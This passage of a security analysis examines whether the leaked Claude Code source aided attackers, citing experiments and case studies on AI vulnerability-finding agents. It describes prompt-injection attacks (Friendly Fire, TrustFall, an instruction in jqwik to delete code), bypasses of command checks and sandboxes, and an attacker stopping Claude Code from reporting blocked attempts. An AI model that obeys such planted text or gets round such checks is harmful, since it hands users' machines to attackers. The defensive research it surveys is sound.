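Within a day, criminals were using news of the leak, rather than the code itself, to spread malware. Trend Micro found GitHub pages offering "leaked Claude Code" downloads that contained two malicious programs. Vidar steals saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Some of these pages appeared near the top of Google's results for people looking for the leaked source.

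The same group had probably been running this scheme since February. It had put the same malware in fake versions of software from more than 25 brands, including AI tools, trading programs and voice changers, and it added Claude Code when the leak made the news. Trend Micro's researchers concluded that the criminals "did not need the source code itself. They needed the hype." The researchers found 104 repositories with related names from the week after the leak and confirmed that two of them distributed malware.

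Under the decision rule for when an attack is profitable, the leak lowered the cost of reaching each victim, because people came looking for the download themselves. It did not lower the cost of finding a flaw, because the scheme didn't use one. A false rumour of a leak might have worked nearly as well. Exposed code can therefore lead to more attacks without making reconnaissance easier, though the effect probably fades as news coverage declines.

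A more technical attack on the same day is easy to confuse with the leak. Someone had published malicious versions of axios, a popular npm package for making web requests. Claude Code uses axios, so people who installed or updated Claude Code through npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC may have received the malware too. VentureBeat describes the malware as unrelated to the leak, and the timing supports this, since that window closed almost an hour before Shou's post made the leak widely known.

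Claude Code's users suffered another attack in October. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered version of the extension that connects Claude Code to a code editor. The attackers inserted 66 lines before the genuine code, which they left unchanged. The added lines gave them access to the user's computer. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, took the extension down.

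Cursor later traced the attack to a key that one of its suppliers, Fireworks AI, had exposed. Up to 5,000 users may have received a tampered version, according to Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026). The attackers did not need Claude Code's source because they could attach their own code to the finished extension and distribute it with the stolen key.

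As of early December 2026, no public report has traced an attack in the wild to the leaked code. Radical Notion's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* counted 34 CVEs for Claude Code in June. Three had a public exploit, but none were in the US agency CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound. The catalogue covers only flaws with a CVE, and a developer whose keys are stolen may never learn how. Even investigators who caught such an attack would struggle to tell whether the attacker had read the leaked source, the minified program or an old advisory. Theft from thousands of developers through a flaw in Claude Code would probably have been discovered within eight months, but a few careful attacks on chosen targets might not have been, and easier reconnaissance should matter most for those.

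### Advisories before and after the leak

Another way to look for an effect is to count the flaws that Anthropic disclosed. The site goard, which displays information from GitHub, lists dated Claude Code advisories up to 21 July 2026. The dates allow a comparison of two 112-day periods.

| | 9 December 2025 to 30 March 2026 | 31 March to 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 9 | 8 |
| Rated high | 7 | 5 |
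| Rated moderate | 1 | 3 |
| Rated low | 1 | 0 |
| About checks on shell commands, judging by title | 4 | 0 |

The leak did not produce a visible jump in advisories. At least two of the eight later advisories are unrelated to the leak, because Anthropic had fixed the flaws before version 2.1.88. One flaw affected only versions older than 2.1.64, according to the vulnerability listing vuln.today, and another affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, according to CVElogic.

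The last row of the table is surprising because Zhou had identified the shell-command checks as one of the areas where readable source would help most, yet none of the later advisories appears to concern them.

Anthropic's changelog shows that between 8 and 17 April the company repaired several weaknesses in these checks, including one that could have let an attacker run any command. None of the later advisories has a title that matches these repairs, and the flaw Adversa AI found is also missing from the list of advisories. The changelog does not name the people who found the weaknesses. They may have been outsiders reading the leaked code, or Anthropic staff reviewing it because they knew outsiders would.

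The apparent pace also depends on the list. For April and May, goard lists five advisories and stack.watch lists eight CVEs. Anthropic had fixed three of those eight before the leaked version, and without them the pace is about the same as before. Counting all eight would mean it had roughly doubled to one a week.

In any case, the counts are too small to show much. If advisories arrived independently and at a steady rate, counts of nine and eight would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with anything from a 70% fall in that rate to a rise of about 160%. The leak could have doubled the rate of discovery without this comparison showing it. The uncertainty is even larger than this range suggests because Anthropic publishes advisories in batches, including four on 6 February.

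Delays between reporting and public disclosure also make the comparison less clear. Rehberger reported a flaw in May 2025 that became public 81 days later, and one that Donenfeld and Vanunu reported in October took 84 days. Chester's took only 27. With delays like the first two, a flaw reported in the first week after the leak would have become public in late June, and one reported in May 2026 might not have been counted.

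Even a clear rise would not have shown that the leak was responsible, because other things changed at the same time:

- AI models were getting better at finding flaws. Nolan notes that Anthropic had already described its Opus models as able to find unknown vulnerabilities on their own.
- Claude Code was gaining users, particularly in large companies, which gave researchers more reason to study it.
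- The leak drew attention to the product. Some people who went looking for flaws in April may have found them by ordinary testing, without opening the leaked files.
- Anthropic kept adding features, and new code brings new flaws. Anthropic's changelog shows that it introduced the PowerShell tool as a preview on 26 March, and by 1 April it was already repairing that tool's permission checks.

New disclosures can be weak evidence of the leak's effects, as a flaw from October shows. Ahmed (2026), in *Claude Code Desktop Flaw Let Malicious HTML Steal Developer Credentials*, reports that the security team Noma Labs found a way for a malicious web page file to steal credentials through the desktop app's preview pane. The leaked package was the command-line program, so this flaw probably has nothing to do with the exposed code, but it would still raise a count of new disclosures.

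All four of these changes should have increased the number of advisories, but it stayed about level. Other changes pushed the number down. Anthropic was fixing weaknesses quickly, sometimes without an advisory, and after 17 April new versions no longer came with easily readable JavaScript. The leak could therefore have had an effect even though the number stayed level.

Individual flaws are no easier to attribute to the leak. One of the two advisories from 25 June describes an escape from the sandbox, which is meant to limit what the agent's commands can reach. The flaw affected versions 2.1.38 to 2.1.162, so it was in the leaked code. GitLab's advisory database credits an outside researcher who reported it through HackerOne. It looks like the sort of flaw that readable source might help someone find, but it involved git worktrees, a feature for keeping several working copies of a project,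 and Anthropic had published an advisory about another worktree flaw in April. The researcher could have started from the leaked source, from that advisory or from neither.

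## Experiments that vary what an AI attacker knows

Counting advisories could not separate the effect of the Claude Code leak from everything else that changed in the spring of 2026. An experiment can separate them better by varying how much information the same attacker gets about the same program. This is hard with people, because they remember what they learned the first time they searched the program. A language-model agent starts each attempt with no memory of the last, so researchers can run it hundreds of times and change only the information it gets.

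The information given to an AI attacker can be source code, a description of a known flaw, or a patch (the vendor's fix for a flaw). A leak like Claude Code's supplies source code. The best-known early experiments varied descriptions instead, so their results don't measure how much a leak helps an attacker.

### Descriptions of known flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI agents on 40 flaws in 25 open-source projects. Outside researchers had earned rewards for reporting these flaws. The agents always had the full source code, its history and a running copy of the program, but the hints varied across four levels. Agents got no hint at the first level, the general type of weakness at the second, the type and the title of the original report at the third, and the whole report at the fourth. Each agent had up to three attempts per flaw to produce an exploit that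 worked on the flawed version and failed on a repaired one.

With no hint, the best agent succeeded on 12.5% of the flaws and two agents failed on all of them. With the full report, success rates ranged from 32.5% to 67.5%. Together, the eight agents had 13 successes out of 320 without a hint and 150 out of 320 with the report. Model fees totaled about $1,175 without a hint and $384 with the report, or about $90 and $2.60 per success. Part of this 35-fold difference comes from a script, given only to agents with the report, that checked whether their exploit worked.

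Smaller hints helped too. When the agents knew only the type of weakness, the total rewards for the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705, although a few flaws with large rewards can greatly affect such a total. In one case, the report's title contained the flaw's CVE number, and Claude Code looked up the official description on the web.

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, also varied the description, but their agents had no source code. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacked 40 web applications with critical flaws, sometimes with the flaw's public description and sometimes without. The paper's introduction gives the best success rate with a description as 13%, but its results section gives 25% with one and 13% without. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects later results on the same test, lists the best original rates as 12.5% with a description and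 10% without. It also cites an audit that led to repairs in the test's grading.

On those figures, the description changed the result by one flaw out of 40. An attempt cost between $0.60 and $1.70 depending on the agent, and each agent tried every flaw five times, so a success cost between $24 and $85 with or without the description. One reason for the small difference is that a description can direct an agent to a hard flaw when an easier one is available. Zhu and colleagues found that one agent, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions because it went after easier flaws.

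An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a much larger effect. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on a small set of publicly known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws when it was given their descriptions and 7% when it wasn't. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), GPT-3.5, several open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none.

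Newer models depend much less on being told about a flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report tests of a model that Anthropic first released only to selected partners. They gave it a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. It also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

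#### Why these gains don't measure the value of source code

An attacker who has a description of a flaw can skip most of the search, because they already know that the flaw exists, what kind it is and often roughly where to look. An attacker who has only the source code still has to find the flaw. The agents in BountyBench had all of the source code from the start, but without hints they failed about 96% of the time. The 35-fold saving came from the reports, so it doesn't measure the value of leaked source code.

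A patch is closer to a description than to source code, because it shows which lines the vendor changed. Carlini and colleagues call it "a roadmap to the bug". An attacker can often get a patch without a leak, as Datadog's researchers did when they compared two releases of Claude Code's editor extension. None of these experiments separately measured how much a patch helps an attacker.

Comments in leaked source code can partly describe security flaws. The comment about Claude Code's limit on very long commands was roughly the kind of hint that BountyBench's agents got at the second level. Most of the security comments in the leaked code concerned problems that Anthropic had already dealt with, so they were weaker hints than a report of a live flaw.

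### Source code compared with a running product

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, ran the most direct test of whether access to source code makes flaws easier to find. They collected 132 flaws in open-source applications and had six AI agents look for each one twice, once with only the running application and once with a read-only copy of the source as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5 in model fees.

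All 132 were business-logic flaws, in which a program fails to enforce its rules about who may do what. In one, a log-management program checked whether users had permission to create an access token, but not whether they could create one for somebody else. An ordinary user could therefore get a token with an administrator's powers. The researchers changed product names and other identifying details so that the agents couldn't simply recall a published flaw.

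| Model | Flaws found without source | Flaws found with source | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 28 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 33 | 2.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 18 | 28 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 10 | 5.0 |
| All six | 88 of 792 | 143 of 792 | 1.6 |

Source code helped every model. On average, the agents needed nine attempts per success without it and about five and a half with it. With a limit of $5 per attempt, the average cost per success was at most $45 without source code and $28 with it.

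The effect is probably real. At least one agent found 22 of the flaws only with source, and five only without it. If source made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. The size of the effect is less certain, because each agent had only one attempt per flaw in each condition. When the researchers repeated ten successful attempts, five failed.

Source code helped less than might be expected. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes the extra work of testing web applications without it, in which the model has to keep sessions going, craft inputs and interpret responses over many steps. Source code should reduce some of that work. But when Yang and colleagues reviewed all 1,353 failed attempts, the most common problem, in about 35% of them, was that the agent didn't work out which rule the application was supposed to enforce.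 An agent still has to work that out when it has the source code, which shows only what the program does. Agents also didn't always act on the problems they saw. Kimi K2.6 read code that let a user stop a running job without checking whose job it was, but never tried to stop another user's job.

This experiment differs from the Claude Code leak in two ways. The agents without source had no copy of the program, whereas everyone who installed Claude Code had the minified file, so the gain from the leak should be smaller. But many of the flaws in Claude Code's permission check came from patterns that missed certain inputs. These gaps are visible in the code, so source may help more with finding them than with finding business-logic flaws.

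Access to source code didn't clearly help agents when they had a larger budget. Yang and colleagues retested ten flaws that no agent had found, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50, and added two newer models. One of these, GPT-6 Astra, refused every task. The other models succeeded eight times, five of them without source code, which is too few successes to support any conclusion about long searches.

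#### Information that attackers already have

Knowing the product's name helped at least as much as having its source. When Yang and colleagues restored the product names and version numbers for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. Some of the gain came from models remembering published flaws, and some from knowing how the product worked. The names also sometimes misled the models. Overall, 64 attempts changed from failure to success and 17 from success to failure.

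Agents also do better when they can run the program and see the result. *SWE-Test* (2026) tests whether agents can predict inputs that will make a C or C++ program reach a chosen point in its code. For seven setups of Claude Code, feedback from running the program raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 36.4%.

The percentages come from different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable. But anyone attacking Claude Code in early 2026 knew its name and could run it on their own computer as often as they liked. Chester's search sped up for a similar reason, after he found a way to submit commands directly to the permission check.

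### Code that is hard to read

When vendors ship a product to users, everyone has the unreadable version of its code, so the better comparison is between that version and readable source. Zhou and Savchenko disagreed about this without testing it. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to a direct test in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*.

The researchers had four AI agents search 40 JavaScript applications averaging about 37,000 lines, each with one flaw that became public after the release of the agents' underlying models. The agents searched the original code and then versions made harder to read. One version was produced with JS-Obfuscator, a conventional tool that renames things, encodes text and rearranges the order of operations. Another was produced with AntiAgent, the researchers' own tool, which adds harmless code meant to mislead AI agents,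 such as a safety check whose result the program ignores.

The table shows the average number of known flaws each agent found over three runs and the model fees per flaw, calculated from the totals.

| Agent | Original code | Conventional obfuscation | AntiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-6.1-sol) | 25 ($0.48 each) | 20 ($0.83) | 12 ($1.23) |
| Claude Code (Opus 5.5) | 40 ($0.86) | 21 ($4.25) | 18 ($4.55) |
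| ZCode (GLM-5.3) | 28 ($0.28) | 21 ($3.82) | 11 ($1.44) |
| OpenAnt (GPT-6.1-sol) | 35 ($3.35) | 19 ($11.25) | 14 ($22.57) |

Conventional obfuscation made each flaw between 1.7 and 14 times as expensive to find. This suggests that readable code is worth a lot to attackers, as Zhou's side argues, but the increase may not apply to Claude Code, whose distributed file was only minified. Minification leaves text in plain view and makes a file smaller. JS-Obfuscator made the programs 2.6 times as large, which adds to the cost because model providers charge by the amount of text a model reads.

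JS-Obfuscator also damaged some programs. The known exploits stopped working on three of the 40, so a few of the flaws that agents failed to find may no longer have existed.

A smaller test by Tian and colleagues is closer to minification. They changed only variable and function names in the most important functions, and Codex found 22 flaws instead of 25. This fits Savchenko's view that models handle minified code well, but the evidence is weak because the test used one agent and left many names unchanged.

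People seem to depend on names much more. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues ran five controlled experiments with students from four universities (*A Family of Experiments to Assess the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, 2014). The students had to understand or attack parts of two Java programs, some in clear form and some obfuscated. Renaming identifiers did more to stop them completing the attacks than the more elaborate method of adding conditions whose outcome is fixed but hard for a reader to predict. Students aren't professional attackers, but Chester, who is a professional, also had to spend part of his evening giving functions sensible names. If a model can do that part of the job, the names in a leaked file are worth less to an attacker who has a model.

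### Compiled programs

Compiled code is further from the original than minified code, and until recently, reading it took scarce skills and a lot of time.

Carlini and colleagues describe how Claude Mythos Preview looks for vulnerabilities in software without access to its source code. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from the compiled program. The researchers then give it both the reconstruction and the compiled program and ask it to find vulnerabilities, checking its ideas against the compiled program where necessary. They found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way, including some that could let an attacker shut down servers remotely or take full control of a smartphone.

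This shows that a strong model can find serious flaws without the vendor's source. It doesn't show that searching without source costs no more than searching with it, because Anthropic doesn't compare success rates or costs for the same program with and without source. Most of the flaws were still unpatched at the time, so outsiders couldn't check the details.

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) reports tests on 64 vulnerable functions in 20 commercial Windows software components. Standard coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, each found at least 49. The researchers' own agent, SLYP, had tools for exploring compiled code and pausing a running program, and it found all 64. The best conventional analysis tool found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

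The gap was much wider when the agents had to prove that a flaw was real by crashing the program. SLYP did so in 67.5% of cases and the standard agents in none. These results suggest that better tools can overcome much of the difficulty of working without source code. Lee and colleagues did not test the same agents with the source code, however, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from not having it. *Veritas* (2026) takes a similar approach, tracing how data moves through the compiled program and then running the program to confirm each suspected flaw.

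Claude Code became a compiled program in April 2026. In July, the company bem (2026) published a log of taking the program apart with an AI model and a decompiler, a tool that turns processor instructions back into something like source code. The switch therefore didn't stop outsiders from examining the permission checks in detail. The company reported mostly minor flaws, listed more parts that it had checked and found sound than parts with problems, and called the program "a hardened codebase".

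### How much source code would save an attacker

Researchers can express the value of source code as a search difficulty factor, λ, the number of times harder flaws are to find without the source than with it. If finding a flaw takes effort R without the source, it takes R/λ with it, so a leak saves R × (1 − 1/λ). The saving grows as λ rises, and is zero when λ is 1, which is the case when models read the shipped program as well as they read the source.

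The earlier example of a $15,000 attack assumed that exposed code would cut the cost of the search from $5,000 to $1,000 (a λ of 5). With the λ of 1.6 that Yang and colleagues' results imply, the search would cost about $3,100, and the whole attack would become about 13% cheaper instead of 27%.

The value of λ depends on what attackers had before the leak. For software that runs only on a vendor's servers, they start with only the running product, and 1.6 is a reasonable first guess. For a program that users already have in minified form, λ should be lower, perhaps not far above 1 for an attacker with a good model. For a heavily obfuscated program, it could be 5 or more. Tian and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has no untransformed copy of the code, so a leak would undo the protection their tool gives. A vendor that works harder to hide its code therefore loses more protection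 if the code leaks.

Better models may not push λ towards 1. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code was the best of the four agents on readable code but lost the most when the code was obfuscated, and all four agents found about half the flaws in the obfuscated code. Yang and colleagues' results are mixed. Access to source code helped the strongest model relatively little, but it more than doubled GPT-5.4's success rate and moved it from fourth of the six models to second. Stronger models find more flaws in compiled and obfuscated code, but they also find more in source code, and λ depends on the ratio between the two.

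The price of the search matters as well as the ratio. If an AI agent can find a flaw for $100 with source and λ is 5, finding the same flaw costs $500 without it. The leak cuts the search cost by 80%, but the $400 saved hardly matters to an attacker who must spend $10,000 writing and delivering the exploit. Real searches would cost more than those in these experiments, because every program tested contained a flaw that the researchers already knew about. Carlini and colleagues found one serious flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50, but they could not have known in advance which of their thousand runs would succeed.

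An average can also hide flaws that agents find only with source code. At least one of the six agents found each of 22 flaws in Yang and colleagues' study when it had the source, but none found them without it. These flaws may matter more than the average saving to a patient attacker who needs one good flaw in a particular product.

### Knowing a system prompt or a defence

Attackers might also learn from a leak how a tool is defended against prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). Most of these defences had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' tests. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

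This is strong evidence that designers should assume attackers will adapt, as Shannon advised for ciphers. It is weaker evidence about the value of secrecy, because the adapted attacks differed from the original tests in effort and feedback as well as knowledge. An attacker who can try many inputs and see the results can adapt to a defence without reading its design.

Tian and colleagues came closer to isolating how much knowledge helps an attacker, though they tested a defence that hides flaws in code. Codex found 25 of the 40 flaws in the original programs, but only 12 in the versions protected by AntiAgent. It found 15 when the researchers warned it that the code might contain such a defence, and 17 when they also described the types of trick and had it remove comments and unused code first. With this help, Codex made up less than half of the 13 detections it had lost to the defence.

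The March leak can have added very little to what attackers knew about Claude Code's system prompt, because outsiders could already get the prompt by asking the tool for it. The leaked details of how the harness shortens long conversations may have been more useful for prompt injection, but nobody has published a test of whether attacks that use those details work more often.

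## Attacks that work on both open and closed coding agents

Some coding agents are open source and others are closed, which allows a rougher comparison outside the laboratory. OpenAI and Google publish the source code of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Anthropic has tried to keep Claude Code's source private, and Cursor's code is also closed. If secrecy gave strong protection, the open products should have more serious flaws than the closed ones, or people should have found their flaws sooner.

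### One team's reports on four products

The fairest comparison comes from a single team that looked for the same mistakes across coding agents. *Bad Vibes*, a Black Hat Asia conference talk by two researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026), described 81 reports they had sent to the makers of more than twenty agents. The flaws involved checks that let forbidden commands through, weak protection of sensitive files, and ways out of the sandbox.

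| Product | Source of the harness | Command checks | File protection | Sandbox escapes | All reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Closed | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | Closed | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | Open | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Open | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The two closed products had 27 reports between them, and the two open ones had 16. If secrecy gave strong protection, we would expect the closed products to have fewer. The gap is too small to show that openness makes a product safer, because a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight if each report were equally likely to concern either pair.

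The slides show code from Claude Code's sandbox with the developers' comments intact, so the researchers had readable source for at least that part, and "closed" also needs some qualification. Without the sandbox escapes, the totals are 21 and 11.

Public lists of CVEs are a poor way to compare vendors. The team sent 16 reports to the makers of Codex and Gemini CLI, but the CVE column lists no CVEs for either agent. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say that most large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs, and they warn that an agent with few CVEs probably has many vulnerabilities.

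These products share flaws because each harness has to decide whether a command is safe before the shell runs it, and shells and file systems accept many ways of writing the same command or path. Developers can misjudge a command whether their code is open or closed. An earlier investigation by the researcher Ari Marzouk had a similar result. According to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*, Marzouk found more than thirty vulnerabilities over six months and successfully attacked every tool tested, including Gemini CLI, Cursor and Claude Code.

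### The flaw in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI is the best evidence for the view that public code speeds up the discovery of flaws. Google released it on 25 June 2025, and the security company Tracebit reported a serious flaw two days later. By comparison, Rehberger reported the data-stealing flaw in Claude Code in late May 2025, about three months after its first release.

The fault was in Gemini CLI's permission check. Users could approve a harmless command for the rest of a session, but the check compared later commands with it so loosely that a harmful one could pass as approved. Instructions hidden in a project's documentation could get the model to propose such a command. A weakness in the display also let an attacker hide the harmful part from the user.

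Tracebit doesn't say whether its researchers found the loose comparison by reading the code or by testing. They criticise the way the program extracted the name of a command, so they had probably read that part by the time they wrote their account. They credit "some experimentation" for the display weakness. Several other people independently found the loose comparison within a month. Public code may have helped them, but a tester without it would also think of attaching a forbidden command to an approved one.

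Tracebit also looked at Codex and Claude Code, and neither appeared vulnerable. Both analysed commands more carefully, and their models seemed better at resisting the planted instructions. Codex CLI's code was also public, so openness can't fully explain why Gemini CLI was vulnerable. Gemini CLI was two days old and had a weak command check.

Google first rated the report low severity, then raised the rating on 23 July and released a fix on 25 July. Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default, but Google stressed in its reply to Tracebit that the tool supports several kinds of sandbox and shows a permanent red warning to anyone working without one.

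Public code probably helped more with a later flaw. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that a bug on Windows had made Gemini CLI fall back on a crude comparison. After Google's initial fix, the more careful check still did not cover some ways of running a program in PowerShell. The researchers' slides include the check's code, and anyone who knows PowerShell well can see the gap from a few lines. Someone without the source could have found it by trial and error, but would have had to guess which unusual command forms to try.

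### Friendly Fire

If an attack built for a closed agent also works on an open one, it probably didn't depend on the closed agent's secrets. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, demonstrated such an attack in *Friendly Fire* (2026).

The researchers took a copy of an ordinary open-source library and added a malicious program, files that made the program look like a security tool, and a short passage of documentation recommending it. They then asked each agent to test the library's security. Both agents were in modes where a classifier decides which actions need the user's approval. The agents read the documentation, judged the program to be safe and ran it without asking, which gave the attacker control of the computer.

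The underlying cause is that the agent trusted an outsider's account of what the outsider's files were for. A human reviewer might make the same mistake, but would be less likely to run a suspect library's own tools to check whether the library was safe.

The institute designed the attack for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same attack then worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex CLI running GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, but ran it anyway. The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate, so it is unclear how reliable the attack was on each agent.

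Neither company's disclosure policy covered the attack. The institute still told both companies about it and offered to help them reproduce it, but reports no reply from either. It wants governments to reconsider plans to use such agents for cyber defence, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as one that vendors can't fix. The finding that the same files worked on both products doesn't depend on whether vendors can fix the problem.

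### TrustFall

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, describes a trust rule that several products share. When a developer opens a project, the agent asks whether to trust the folder. If the developer agrees, the project's settings can start MCP servers, which are programs that the project's author chooses and that run with all of the developer's permissions. An attacker doesn't have to fool the model, because the harness starts these programs before the model does anything.

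The company first developed this attack against Claude Code, then tried it on Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Pressing Enter once was enough on all four because trust was the default answer. Claude Code skipped the trust prompt on automated build systems, where nobody is present to answer it.

The products gave users different amounts of information. Gemini CLI showed a warning that listed the servers by name, while Cursor CLI showed a warning without a list. Claude Code and Copilot CLI showed only a general question about trust. Earlier versions of Claude Code showed a specific warning with an option to leave the servers off, but Anthropic removed it in version 2.1. Gemini CLI, the open product, therefore had the most informative dialog of the four, but pressing Enter was equally dangerous in all of them.

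Anthropic declined the report because, in its view, a user who trusts a folder has consented to everything in the project's configuration, so the product was working as designed. Adversa AI accepted that Anthropic could set the boundary there, but argued that users could not give informed consent to something the dialog did not mention. Adversa AI did not report the issue separately to the other three vendors because "you can responsibly disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention", so those vendors' views are missing here.

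Codex CLI was not among the four products. Vaughan (2026), in *The TrustFall Vulnerability*, a post on a blog about Codex, argues that it is not affected. Its absence from Adversa AI's list doesn't support this claim, because the company lists only the tools it tested. Codex CLI also had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-61260. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that the program ran commands from a project's MCP settings at startup without asking for permission. Claude Code had nearly the same flaw (CVE-2025-59536), one of those that Donenfeld and Vanunu found. Codex CLI's harness was published and Claude Code's was not, but both programs trusted a file that a stranger could write.

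### Browsers inside five tools

Many coding tools now include a small web browser so the agent can preview web pages it has built. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, explains that the researchers started from three rules that ordinary browsers enforce. A web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. Vendors had relaxed restrictions to make their browsers more useful to the agent, and each of the five products broke one of the rules.

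| Product | What a hostile page or file could do | Vendor's response by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Have the agent run a command after one keypress | Fixed on 1 October, three weeks after the report, with no reply to the researchers |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | Fixed on 13 October, before the researchers had reported it |
| Codex | Read the user's other files | No reply to the report of 27 July and no fix, though OpenAI told The Register it was working on one |
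| VS Code | Read the user's other files | Microsoft declined the report and had not fixed the flaw |
| Claude Desktop | Read the user's other files | Anthropic declined the report, then accepted a matching one that Noma Security filed a day later |

Most of the dates come from *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that its report is partly advertising. It was unclear whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw it accepted.

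Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that the user had agreed to trust the project, the same argument Anthropic had used against TrustFall. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable", so everybody agrees to trust the project.

Some of these products are hard to classify as open or closed. Codex CLI runs in a terminal, so the browser must belong to another part of Codex, and the CLI's published code may reveal little about it. The most useful comparison is between VS Code, whose core is open source, and Claude Desktop, which is closed. Both limited a local page to its own project folder but failed to apply that limit to background scripts the page could start.

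### Why prompt injection needs little reconnaissance

In Friendly Fire and in the attack on Gemini CLI, the attacker had to get the model to follow the planted text and the harness to allow what the model then proposed. An attacker can work on both at once without reading any code, by testing the text on an ordinary copy of the product, watching what the agent does, and revising the text. Victims use the same program, so an injection that works reliably on the attacker's copy will probably work on theirs.

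The AI Now Institute's researchers noticed that Claude Code often inspected a program before running it, and they prepared their files accordingly. They add that an attacker can learn from a model's replies which details it treats as suspicious, then change or remove them one at a time.

Testing drafts of an attack mostly takes money and patience. Suppose a run costs $1 and an attacker tests 50 drafts ten times each, for a total of $500. If reading the harness's source halved the number of drafts, it would save $250, less than 2% of the cost of the $15,000 attack in the earlier example. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because most of the tests would be checking how the model reacts.

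Some attackers are not known to have tested their attacks. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, added a plain instruction for AI agents to delete the library's tests and the code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but according to the AI Now Institute, other agents did not.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, 15 of them involving coding agents. The organisers designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the setup shows how much information experts considered reasonable for an attacker to have. Competitors could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They could see which tools the agent had used, but not the tools' full definitions. A real attacker would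 usually know less about the victim's conversation, and a leak of the harness wouldn't reveal it, because the conversation is on the victim's computer.

### Where knowledge of the harness can help

Making an injection work across many users is harder than making it work once, because users ask their agents for different things. *QueryIPI* (2025) provides the best evidence that inside knowledge helps with this. It used coding agents' leaked internal prompts to guide an automated search for malicious tool descriptions that would take effect whatever the user asked. The descriptions were developed on simulated agents and then worked on real ones.

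That only partly supports the alarm over leaks, because the knowledge that helped was the text of the prompts, which people could get from Claude Code without a leak. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) also treats the system prompt as security-critical. A vendor that relies on that text for safety has a problem even if its source code never leaks.

The harness's own rules are harder to learn by asking the agent. Zhou's idea about instructions that survive compaction depends on such rules, but it is untested. The limit on long commands that Adversa AI described after the leak is a stronger example, because an attacker who didn't know about the limit might never have tried a command long enough to exceed it.

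Having the source code also lets an attacker do more of the planning offline, where the vendor can't see it. When an attacker tests the tool itself, the model runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can see failed attempts and may close the account. Chester had to stop Claude Code from reporting his blocked attempts. None of the studies above measured how much offline planning helps, but it would matter most to a careful attacker who wants to keep a method secret until it is used.

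How much an attacker can learn from the source code depends on how the coding agent checks whether a command may run. If the harness compares commands against a list of patterns, an attacker can read the list and look for a gap. The modes that the AI Now Institute attacked relied on an AI classifier for much of this check, and an attacker has to test the classifier on a running copy.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

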